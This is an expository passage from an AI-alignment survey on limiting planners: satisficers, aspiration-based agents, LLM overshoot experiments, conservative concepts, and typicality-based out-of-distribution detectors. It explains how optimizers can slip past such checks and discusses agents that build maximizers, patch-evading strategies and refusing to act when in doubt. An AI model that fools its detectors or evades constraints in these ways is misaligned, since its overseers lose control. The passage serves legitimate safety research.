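However, flooding the room also passes the threshold. Yudkowsky points out that a planner has many stages, and one stage that optimizes hard for something else could determine which plan is chosen. For example, the algorithm that suggests plans might minimize disk space, and "fill the room with water" might take less space to store than "add four buckets and shut down safely". The later stages would accept the flooding plan because it is good enough.

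The satisficer might also build a maximizer, since that could be a simple way to reach 0.999. Armstrong makes this argument for an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

expected score with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected score with a satisficer in charge

If a satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its goal, it could also meet the goal by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer handle the plan. For a self-improving agent, rewriting itself may be easier than carrying out the plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless programmers manage to forbid every version of this move. He makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers.

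The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it. Several commenters asked why an agent that already expects a high enough score would bother to change. One reply was that staying a satisficer might not always give a high enough score, and another commenter found an example of this.

Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. The game starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses them, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects

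½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximizer would hold out for ten and expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Sally meets her goal only if she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

If Sally chose a strategy for the whole game instead of one move at a time, she could plan to refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often act like a maximizer. But nine is the highest expected prize in the game, so her threshold rules out every strategy except the best one. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the nine paperclips and remain a satisficer. This is a good reason to set thresholds well below the maximum.

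Another commenter proposed a score of 1 for between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 for any other number. An agent with this goal wouldn't turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong replied that the agent would already be a maximizer of a bounded score. It would therefore try to make success as certain as possible, like the agent with the capped score.

Designers might also require that the expected score never fall back below the threshold. According to a reply in the discussion, the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because without new information its expected score could never fall.

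The most plausible version of Armstrong's worry came from a commenter, who suggested that a satisficer might build a separate machine to gather resources for it, without rewriting itself. The satisficer would stop once it had enough, but the machine might carry on without supervision.

### Counting the plans that pass

A satisficer treats all plans that pass its threshold as equally acceptable, so the threshold doesn't determine which one it chooses. A maximizer rarely has this problem because plans rarely tie exactly for the highest score.

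Suppose 500 ordinary plans and 10,000 strange ones pass. If the agent picks one at random, the chance that it is strange is

10,000 / (10,000 + 500) ≈ 95%

Raising the threshold could make this worse. If a higher threshold lets through 50 ordinary plans and 5,000 strange ones, the chance is 99%.

An agent that considers plans one at a time and takes the first that passes may do much better, depending on which plans tend to come up first. If each ordinary plan is *k* times as likely as each strange plan to be the next proposal, the chance of ending up with a strange one is

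10,000 / (10,000 + 500*k*)

| *k* | Chance that the accepted plan is strange |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The order in which plans are proposed therefore matters more than the threshold. A generator that imitates people would mostly propose ordinary plans, and an agent that accepts the generator's first plan to pass the threshold is much like a quantilizer with a fixed cutoff score instead of a fixed fraction. But if training on high scores makes the generator propose strange plans more often, the threshold doesn't prevent this.

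### Combining many assessors

One way to make strange plans rarer among those that pass is to test each plan with several of the safety assessors that Byrnes imagines, such as one for helpfulness and one for honesty. He thinks adding up their scores would probably be a mistake, because an extremely high score from one could outweigh catastrophic scores from the others. Before adding the scores, he would apply strongly diminishing returns to each, or perhaps set a minimum acceptable level, though he has no firm view on the details.

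Suppose an ordinary plan scores 5 with each of four assessors, and a strange plan scores 1 with three of them and *x* with the fourth.

- If the agent adds up the scores, the strange plan wins when *x* is above 17.
- If it adds up their logarithms, the strange plan wins only when *x* is above 625.
- If every score must be at least 3, the strange plan fails however large *x* is.

Diminishing returns make a large error by one assessor less damaging, and minimum levels make it harmless. Neither protects against a plan that all the assessors overrate.

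The benefit depends on whether the assessors make different mistakes. In the counting example, a second assessor that passes 90% of the ordinary plans and 5% of the strange ones leaves 450 ordinary and 500 strange plans. If a third assessor is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves 405 ordinary and 25 strange plans, so a random choice would be strange only about 6% of the time. But if the third assessor passes the same 500 strange plans as the second, a random choice would be strange about 55% of the time.

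Assessors trained on the same videos might well share mistakes, as the three networks that Nguyen and colleagues fooled with the same images did.

Adding assessors could also protect things that none of them measures. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that an agent with many goals would find it hard to neglect something else that people value, because it would probably be connected to one of those goals. For example, a plan that keeps people healthy, honest with each other and free from harm may also have to preserve some of their friendships. This argument is plausible for plans that involve real people, but a simulation could break many of these connections at once.

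### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has started a program to build agents that don't maximize. He argues that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for a powerful AI to maximize it safely, so such an AI shouldn't maximize anything. He thinks avoiding maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

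*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for agents that do not maximize. The user chooses one or more quantities and a range of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent needs a model with a finite number of situations and actions, must know the probability of each result, and must never be able to return to a situation it has left.

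With a single quantity, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Working backward from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each situation and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any rule it likes, even at random.
3. If the action can't meet the aspiration, the agent shifts the aspiration up or down until the action can meet it, and narrows it if necessary.
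4. It then finds a second action that misses in the opposite direction. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back within the original aspiration and make the candidate action as likely as possible.
5. After acting, it works out a new aspiration for the situation it has reached and starts again from step 2.

Suppose the aspiration is exactly four buckets of water. The candidate action can lead to at most three buckets, and the second action leads to at least six. The agent takes the candidate action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4.

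With several quantities, the range becomes a region. The full set of totals the agent could reach may have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two quantities. Each corner is the result of a fixed reference policy.

Dima and colleagues prove that if any policy can fulfill the aspiration, there are reference policies with which the agent will fulfill it. Given these policies, computation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between situations and at most polynomially with the number of quantities.

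Even an agent that starts with an ordinary threshold may stop behaving like a satisficer. As it shifts and narrows its aspiration range, the top of the range can drop below the highest total still available, and the agent then avoids the maximum.

The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that adds no water 99.9% of the time and 4,000 buckets the other 0.1% also averages four buckets. An agent that aims for an expected flourishing score of 0.7 could similarly choose a 78% chance of the *Sims* future, which scores 0.9, and a 22% chance of a disaster that scores 0.

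Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low, which would count heavily against the 4,000 buckets. Users can also limit the probability of particular events. For example, they could require at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 0.1% chance of a flood, but they would have to think of floods in advance. Heitzig also recommends setting the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to try to make success certain.

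Because the agent may pick its candidate action by any rule, designers can choose a rule that makes it safer. Dima and colleagues consider random choice useful in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". The counting example shows that this depends on how many of the adequate options are strange. Dima and colleagues also propose keeping the agent close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, and away from situations where it could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, because that would bring back the problem they want to avoid.

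Critics of Heitzig's program object that any consistent agent can be described as maximizing something. He agrees that one can always invent a function that an agent's behavior maximizes, but he is concerned with how the behavior came about. A policy found without searching for a maximum needn't lie at an extreme. Another critic argued that the real problem is an AI with the wrong goals, and that seeking power would help with almost any goal. Heitzig replied that he had not yet seen a formal argument that agents that don't maximize would seek power just as often.

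The published tests do little to settle this dispute. Dima and colleagues measured how many attempts it takes to find reference policies in small random environments with two actions per step. The attempts needed seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities, but they could not prove a limit. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning also found usable reference policies for a single quantity. They don't report comparing their agent with a maximizer on a flawed score, which would be the more important test.

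### Whether language models respect a limit

Researchers can give a language model a limited goal in words and see whether the model keeps to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks. Each model attempted each task 10 times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model saw the current state, its reward for each goal and the full history.

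| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Harvest a renewable resource steadily | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude took too much |
| Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models often put everything into one goal |

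In the worst published example, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep two quantities near 100. After about 30 steps, it began raising its consumption of one resource by roughly five units at a time. Near the end it was taking 325 units per step, and it finished 10,978 above the target. The rules gave one point per unit consumed and deducted ten for each unit above the target, so it was earning 325 points for consumption while losing about 110,000.

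Claude started one run of the diminishing-returns task by dividing its units fairly evenly. By step 11 it was putting all ten units into the first goal, and it did so until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the other goal. It was also losing 460 points per step for the imbalance.

Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results but did not eliminate the failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini abandoned one of the goals by the sixth step. In another, Claude alternated between an even split and a 6–4 split and finished with 659 and 571.

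Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that some runs went well to the end, but that once a model began to fail, it usually didn't recover. They chose to publish examples of failures instead of failure rates, so the results show that these failures happen but not how common they are. Newer and larger models might do better.

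The models would have scored higher by doing what the researchers wanted, so a flawed score didn't cause these failures, even though they look like runaway maximization. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own earlier actions or fallen back on a habit of maximizing. They also suggest that training may have added up different goals in a way that made it acceptable to neglect one. The harvesting task fits copying better than maximizing, because GPT-4o mini repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 when it could have taken five units at every step without shrinking the stock.

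Byrnes's planner would compare the expected scores of its plans, so it should avoid mistakes that obviously lower its score. The experiments are more relevant to engineers who hope to restrain a language-model agent by stating a limit in its instructions. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps before one began to climb, so a short test would have missed the problem.

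## Requiring plans to resemble familiar examples

A typicality constraint rejects or penalizes plans that are too unlike the examples from which the detector learned its concept. A score threshold alone doesn't do this, because a strange plan can pass it as easily as an ordinary one.

### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's proposal for such a constraint is the conservative concept, which Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces with a guessing game. (Arbital was a website for technical explanations, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its articles on AI.) One player thinks of a set of numbers and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. The rules below all fit these answers but classify other numbers differently.

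| Rule | Accepts 7? | Accepts 9? | Accepts 9⁹⁹⁹? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule picks "odd numbers" and so accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which is odd but otherwise nothing like the examples, much as a molecular smiley face is nothing like a smiling person. A conservative concept is a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible. A list of the four example numbers accepts the fewest, but it is hardly a rule and allows nothing new.

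In the burrito problem, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the ten contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the other objects need not exclude it. Engineers could add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the AI might still accept one with ricin and, once that was excluded, one with radioactive iodine. A conservative concept could exclude all three poisons without anyone thinking of them, because the five example burritos contained none. It would still have to be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito, and it would have to describe burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

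Commenters suggested that this is just a classifier with a strong bias against false positives, and one proposed a training penalty that counts each false positive a hundred times. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives. However, the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. A penalty applies only to mistakes on labeled examples, so if no example contains ricin, the hundredfold penalty does nothing about ricin.

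In Arbital's *To me, the most natural way*, a commenter proposed that the AI should consider the possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. In the number game, 5 would be a better choice than 9⁹⁹⁹ because it satisfies all four rules. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as conservatism. He suggested that if the positive training examples were fresh burritos and the negative ones were stale, a maximizer might be most confident about a burrito far fresher than any in the training set.

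Yudkowsky would apply conservatism to methods as well as results. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. He doesn't claim this solves the whole problem. An AI with a conservative concept of smiling might count only smiles from real people who feel pleasure, but it could still give everyone heroin, which is a familiar cause of pleasure.

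### The nearest unblocked strategy

Engineers could instead forbid bad options one at a time. The ban on moving more than 50 kilograms of material in the cauldron example was an attempt at this. When a ban removes a maximizer's highest-ranked option, the maximizer often picks the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, this happens because the forbidden behavior probably had a high value by the AI's own standard. Options close to it are likely to have a high value too.

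Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. After they penalize all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin. The programmers penalize each of these plans, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. It looks safe until it is too capable for anyone to edit and thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

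The argument applies only when the AI searches for options that meet some criterion, the domain is too rich for designers to list everything similar to a forbidden option, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the center square can check that no other square plays the same role. Chess fails the third, because programmers can define checkmate exactly and so don't need endless patches to say which final positions count as winning. A planner that maximizes a learned concept of human flourishing meets all three.

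Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of this but doubted it would matter much in practice. He thought a design that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties looked so hopeless that reasonable people wouldn't build it. Yudkowsky suspected the disagreement was really about whether advanced AIs would maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected even Christiano's preferred designs to do so once someone worked out the details.

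Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from approved kinds of plans, not from every conceivable plan that isn't banned. But the approved set also contains extreme cases, which a maximizing planner may select.

### Where a constrained maximizer stops

Let *p*(option) measure how common options of that kind are among the familiar examples. Designers can use it in two ways:

- With a **penalty**, the agent maximizes score + *λ* log *p*(option), where *λ* sets how much familiarity counts.
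- With a **floor**, the agent maximizes the score among options for which *p*(option) is at least some minimum.

Both rules judge each option separately, unlike a KL penalty, which judges how the agent's choices are distributed.

Suppose options differ in a single quantity *x*, such as how much sunshine people get. Among familiar examples, *x* follows a standard normal distribution, so log *p*(*x*) is −*x*²/2 plus a constant. The detector learned that more is better, and its score is *ax*. True value agrees with the score for ordinary amounts but not for extreme ones.

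With the penalty, the agent maximizes *ax* − *λx*²/2. The slope of this expression is *a* − *λx*, which reaches zero at

*x* = *a* / *λ*

The agent therefore stops *a*/*λ* standard deviations from the average. The table shows what this means when *a* is 1.

| *λ* | Where the agent stops | Share of ordinary options at least that far out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 standard deviation | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 standard deviations | 2.3% |
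| 0.25 | 4 standard deviations | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 10 standard deviations | less than 10⁻²³ |

With the floor, the score keeps rising until the agent runs into the limit, so it stops exactly there, at

*x* = √(2 log(highest density / floor))

If a plan's density must be at least 1/3,000 of the highest density, the plan can be at most 4 standard deviations from the mean. The planner chooses the least familiar plan that this rule allows.

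The floor and the penalty both move the edge without removing it. A planner with a floor still picks an extreme option, and the result is good only if true value tracks the score all the way to the limit. One practical advantage of the floor is that the stopping point doesn't depend on *a*. With a penalty, the agent goes twice as far if the detector responds twice as strongly.

In one dimension, designers could choose a strict limit. With a limit of 2 standard deviations above the mean, the agent would pick an option that about 1 in 44 ordinary options match or exceed, so its choice would not be very strange. But plans and situations differ in thousands of ways, which makes strict limits much harder to set.

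### The densest point is not a typical one

Suppose that options differ in 10,000 independent quantities, each with a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the center, where every quantity is average. But the squared distance from the center is the sum of the squares of the 10,000 quantities, and each square averages 1, so an ordinary option lies about √10,000 = 100 from the center. Nearly all options lie between 98 and 102. Although the density at the center is about 10²¹⁷¹ times as high as at an ordinary option, options near the center would practically never occur, because there is vastly more volume farther out.

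Coin tosses show the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so a real series of tosses will contain about 60 heads.

Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. High density therefore differs from typicality, and both rules above use density.

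If a detector responds to only one of the 10,000 quantities, the agent with the penalty moves that quantity to *a*/*λ* and sets the other 9,999 to exactly zero. The result is perfectly average in every respect except one, unlike any familiar example. In a future chosen this way, everyone might be the same kind of person and live the same kind of day.

The floor fails more severely. To accept ordinary options, it has to allow distances of about 100, so it also accepts an option that is 100 standard deviations from the mean in the one quantity the detector rewards and average in all others. Ordinary options almost never exceed 4 standard deviations in any particular quantity.

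Limiting each quantity separately doesn't solve this either. If a detector gives all 10,000 quantities a weight of 0.01, the scores of ordinary options have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that may move each quantity by up to 3 standard deviations can reach a score of 300. The same accumulation of small effects makes image classifiers easy to fool.

Sampling avoids the blandness. If the agent draws an option at random with probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × exp(score(*x*)/*λ*), the rewarded quantity again averages *a*/*λ*, but the other 9,999 quantities vary as they ordinarily do. The option then looks natural except that it is extreme in one respect.

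### House numbers among the frogs and trucks

Either rule requires a model that estimates *p*. Engineers usually train a generative model, which learns to produce new examples like those it has seen. Many such models can also calculate a density for any input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these densities reveal unfamiliar images.

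Researchers trained Glow, a leading generative model of the time, on small photographs of frogs, horses, ships, trucks and similar subjects, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigns each image a density, measured in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher density. New photographs from the familiar set averaged 3.464, while the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number scored as more familiar by about 3,300 bits.

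The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), and when it was trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate pictures of frogs and trucks as more familiar. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. Images that vary less can lie closer to the region where a model trained on more varied images assigns the highest density.

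A density floor would therefore have let a maximizer use house numbers as pictures of animals and vehicles. Yet the model trained on those pictures never generated anything resembling a house number. Another model gave an all-black image a higher density than any other image the researchers tested, but it never generated an all-black image.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing for typicality instead. Their test accepts a batch of one or more inputs if

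| average of −log *p* over the batch − average of −log *p* over the training data | ≤ *ε*

An input can therefore fail if its density is either too high or too low. *ε* was set by repeatedly drawing batches from familiar data held out of training and checking how much the average varied. The test succeeded in several cases where density had failed, but its results for the same pair of image sets differed drastically between generative models.

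The test checks only an input's density, so an unfamiliar input passes if its density is ordinary. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit, which is that the test can't reliably detect data from a different source if that source's typical set lies inside the model's.

An optimizer could easily arrange this. In the example with 10,000 quantities, the log density of ordinary options has a standard deviation of about 71. If the test accepts 99% of ordinary options, the optimizer can take a typical one and move the rewarded quantity by 19 standard deviations without failing. If it also sets every other quantity to its average, it can move the rewarded quantity by about 100 standard deviations, and the log density will be exactly typical.

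The typical set is also hard to define outside simple cases. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the test doesn't carry over directly to general distributions. One proposal is to train a model to translate complicated data into a simple distribution and run the test there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) explains that this is convenient because, if the simple distribution is normal, the typical set is the shell at the expected distance from the center.

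### A perfect density model would not be enough

According to *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), better generative models can't fully solve the problem. The paper shows that density depends on which description of a thing is chosen, even among descriptions that contain the same information.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 meter, and every length is equally common. A 10-centimeter cube has the same probability density as a 1-meter cube when the cubes are measured by edge length. When the same cubes are measured by volume, the smaller one has 100 times the density of the larger one, because small cubes fall within a narrow range of volumes.

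Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, one can redescribe any continuous data so that its density is the same everywhere. The typicality test then treats every input as equally familiar and accepts them all. Other descriptions can give each point almost any desired density, and can even rank the strangest inputs as the most familiar. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that engineers have to build in explicit assumptions about what counts as unusual.

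For Byrnes's planner, those assumptions would come from how the world model represents situations. A simulated household may look very unlike a real one if the model represents people by their minds and relationships, but the two may look alike if it represents people mainly by visible behavior. Plans written in words have a similar problem. Each added detail makes a plan less probable, so a three-sentence version of a disastrous plan could seem more familiar than a three-page version of a good one.

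Many later detectors use the confidence or internal features of a trained classifier instead of estimating density. In 2025, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that these methods don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an airplane confidently if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Detectors based on large pretrained networks are much better at recognizing unfamiliar images, but Stanislav Fort showed in 2022 that small, targeted changes to the pixels could make even the strongest of them accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. This is a serious weakness in a detector used to constrain a planner, because the planner's search is also targeted.

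### Constraints that made better pictures

Despite these problems, typicality constraints have worked well in some practical searches. Without them, a search for the image that most activates a neuron usually produces something like static.

In 2016, Anh Nguyen, who had earlier evolved the fooling images, and his colleagues switched from searching over pixels to searching over the inputs of a generator network, which had learned to turn lists of numbers into realistic images. They adjusted the list until the image strongly activated the neuron they were studying. Many of the results looked almost like photographs. Ponce's experiments with monkeys used a generator of this kind. In a later method, Nguyen and colleagues optimized for both a high score and realism, and added random noise at every step. This produced more varied images because the search sampled from many good ones instead of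 converging on a single best one.

In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues constrained the search without a generator. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. They fixed the strengths at their average across real photographs and let the optimizer change only the positions. This kept the search from producing static, which contains far more fine detail than a photograph. Their method gave recognizable pictures for large modern networks on which older constraints had done poorly. In 2025, Ada Görgün and colleagues instead guided the search with statistics of the network's internal activity on real images, also to remove repetitive patterns and other artifacts.

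The example with 10,000 quantities suggests that these constraints help more than a density floor on pixels would because a good generator keeps the search closer to the few directions along which real photographs vary. Salvatore and colleagues found about 20 effective directions for photographs of one category. In 20 dimensions, ordinary samples lie only about 4.5 standard deviations from the center, so even the most extreme option at that distance is not absurdly far out.

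If a neuron responds most strongly to static, a generator that can draw only photographs will still produce something like a photograph. The realistic picture doesn't show that the detector has improved, and it can mislead a researcher who wants to know what the neuron detects. But a planner only needs to find a good option, so it may benefit from a constraint that keeps its search away from inputs the detector misjudges.

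### Proteins and molecules

Scientists who design proteins, drugs and materials face nearly the same problem as the planner. They train a network to predict a property, such as how brightly a protein glows, and then search for a design with a high predicted value. The network is often wrong about designs unlike its training data, so an unconstrained search can produce proteins that wouldn't fold.

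In 2019, David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten proposed combining the predictor with a generative model of realistic designs. Their method draws samples in proportion to

*p*(design) × probability that the design has the desired property, according to the predictor

The method gives little weight to a design with an excellent prediction if no realistic protein resembles it. In a simulated fluorescent protein design problem, it did better than the other methods tested. Because it samples instead of maximizing, it also avoids designs that are average in every respect but one.

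Brandon Trabucco and colleagues built the caution into the predictor in 2021. During training, they repeatedly searched for designs with high predictions and trained the predictor to score those designs lower while staying accurate on real data. An unfamiliar design would then be chosen only if its prediction was high despite this deliberate underestimate. The method performed well on several kinds of problems, including proteins, superconducting materials and the body shapes of simulated robots. Like VICE, the method lowers the score of whatever the optimizer reaches, but it uses only data collected beforehand.

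Drug designers usually need a molecule to have several properties at once, and each property has its own predictor and training data. In 2025, Tatsuya Yoshizawa and colleagues required every proposed molecule to be similar enough to the training molecules of every predictor. If all the similarity limits were strict, no molecule might satisfy them all, so their program searches for the strictest combination of limits that still permits good designs. When they used it to design candidate cancer drugs, the results included an already approved drug.

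That result is reassuring because the search found something that works. It also shows that such constraints are good at finding improvements close to what people already know. In case the search fails, a chemist can test a molecule in the laboratory before anyone takes it, but nobody could test a future for humanity this way.

### When in doubt, don't

A typicality constraint for Byrnes's agent would have to work on thoughts and plans. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch the agent's thoughts and recognize an edge case, a situation in which its learned concepts and preferences stop making sense. He suggests four signs:

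- A thought assessor gives a wide range of possible values instead of a confident estimate.
- Several assessors that normally agree come apart in a new way.
- The agent's estimate of how good a plan is swings between better and worse than expected as it attends to different aspects of the plan.
- The world model settles on an interpretation that it considers very improbable, which suggests confusion.

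When the program detects such a sign, it could force the thought's valence to be negative, so the agent would drop the plan and look for another. Byrnes summarizes the rule as "When in doubt, just don't do it!"

He had proposed an earlier version in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, which distinguishes confusion from conflict. An agent is confused if two parts of its world model contradict each other even though both have made many correct predictions. It is conflicted if it expects one part of a plan to be very rewarding and another part to be very bad. In the trolley problem, for example, a person can save several lives only by causing someone's death.

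Byrnes suggests handling conflict within a thought by giving each of its parts a veto. Suppose the parts of a plan have predicted rewards of 9, 8, 7 and −5. Averaging them gives 4.75, which makes the plan attractive, but an agent that uses the lowest value gets −5 and rejects the plan. The idea of filling the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure would presumably score well on some of the agent's values and very badly on others, so the veto would stop it.

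The veto requires an agent with many values, but in the purest version of the plan for human flourishing, the agent has only one. With a single assessor, there would also be no disagreement to detect, so engineers would have to add others.

The remaining signs might not appear. A detector can be confidently wrong, as the fooling images show. The agent might also understand the *Sims* future well, in which case its world model would show no confusion. Byrnes's signs are most likely to appear in situations that the agent finds puzzling, but some of the worst futures could be simple and easy to predict.

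Byrnes also considered that the agent might have 50 motivations, each with its own strange extremes, and that all the extremes might overlap somewhere. He was optimistic that this wouldn't be a big problem, partly because a brain-like agent might form human-like concepts, and partly because killing everyone would so egregiously misread what people find acceptable.

### Paralysis and the temptation to loosen the rule

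An agent that rejects every doubtful plan may do nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous unless someone has put the agent in charge of an emergency, such as a burning airplane. He would write into its code that doing nothing is always acceptable, because an AI's inaction won't cause an irreversible global catastrophe. A cautious agent could still invent useful technology, including a safer successor.

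A commenter objected that inaction also has consequences. If an AI controls a runaway trolley and shuts down when it faces a hard choice, the people on the track die. Byrnes replied that trains don't need an AGI, and that humans or narrower AI systems could do such jobs until people had something better. The commenter answered that people need AGI mainly to keep them alive as long as possible, and that such a system would constantly face choices in which every option harms someone. Another commenter suggested that an agent with no good choice should gather information and keep its options open. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever would be a bad policy in the long run, but he didn't want to trust an early AGI with anything more ambitious.

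Long plans make paralysis likely even when the detector of edge cases is quite accurate. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps, and a plan has 500 steps. The chance that an ordinary plan passes is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

For 90% of such plans to pass, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02% per step. The easiest way to lower it is to make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more of the steps that should worry people.

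Byrnes expects that if the agent never gets anything done, programmers will turn down its caution until it becomes useful, and he doesn't know whether enough caution would remain to keep it safe. He thinks some trade-off between safety and ability is unavoidable and hopes that governments and companies can agree not to give up too much safety. The owners of a quantilizer face the same pressure, because they gain something every time they lower *q*.

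### Good futures that look wrong

A familiarity rule can't distinguish unfamiliar improvements from unfamiliar disasters. For most of history, close to half of all children died before growing up. An AI that learned about human life from examples of that period would have flagged a world in which nearly every child survives. A rule that rejects the *Sims* future because nobody has lived that way may reject the end of aging or poverty for the same reason.

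Requiring plans to resemble present-day examples could even add to the pull toward the frozen society that Byrnes fears, since a society that never changes resembles those examples perfectly.

Conservative planning gives some protection here, because taking over the world would be a very unfamiliar way to preserve it. But designers would have to apply the rule to the whole plan, not just its steps. Hiring staff, buying companies and lobbying politicians are all ordinary activities, but enough of them could add up to more control than anyone has ever had.

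### Overrated familiarity

The familiarity detector is also a learned function with errors. A planner that maximizes score among the plans the detector accepts will choose a strange plan if the detector wrongly accepts one that scores higher than the ordinary plans.

Suppose the test accepts only one strange plan in 1,000. If the planner considers a million strange plans, about 1,000 pass, and the planner picks the highest-scoring plan among these and the ordinary ones. The test has removed most of the strange plans, but the planner still prefers those that remain. If the planner considered only 100 strange plans, the test would have a 90% chance of rejecting them all. A test that is adequate for a weak search can therefore be useless for a powerful one.

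The two detectors may also make related errors. If both rely on the world model's representation of a person, and simulated people activate it almost as strongly as real ones, the *Sims* future will score high on both flourishing and familiarity. A familiarity test helps most when it uses information that the concept detector doesn't use.

Yudkowsky raises the same worry about his own proposal. He hopes that the central idea of conservatism is simple enough to have no loopholes, but thinks that even a conservative concept could include a few dangerous cases, which a powerful search would find. He suggests having the AI report unusual steps to its users for approval, or defining "conservative" so that it also excludes any option that is unusual in being the only acceptable one with an extremely high score. In the example with 10,000 quantities, this definition would rule out the option 100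 standard deviations from average, because no ordinary option comes close to its score. But any plan an optimizer selects is unusual in at least one way, because the optimizer selected it, and Yudkowsky suspects that such a definition would create strange problems of self-reference.

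## Improving the detector and asking people when it is unsure

Soft maxima, thresholds and familiarity rules leave the detector's mistakes in place and are meant to keep the planner away from them. Engineers could instead make the detector harder to fool, or let people decide the cases it can't classify. If the highest scores reliably went to good options, there would be no need to limit the planner's search.

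### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst input an attacker could make from each example. It looks for the weights that minimize

average over the examples of (largest loss within distance *ε* of the example)

Researchers call this a min-max objective because an inner search makes each image as misleading as possible, while an outer search improves the network's answers to those images.

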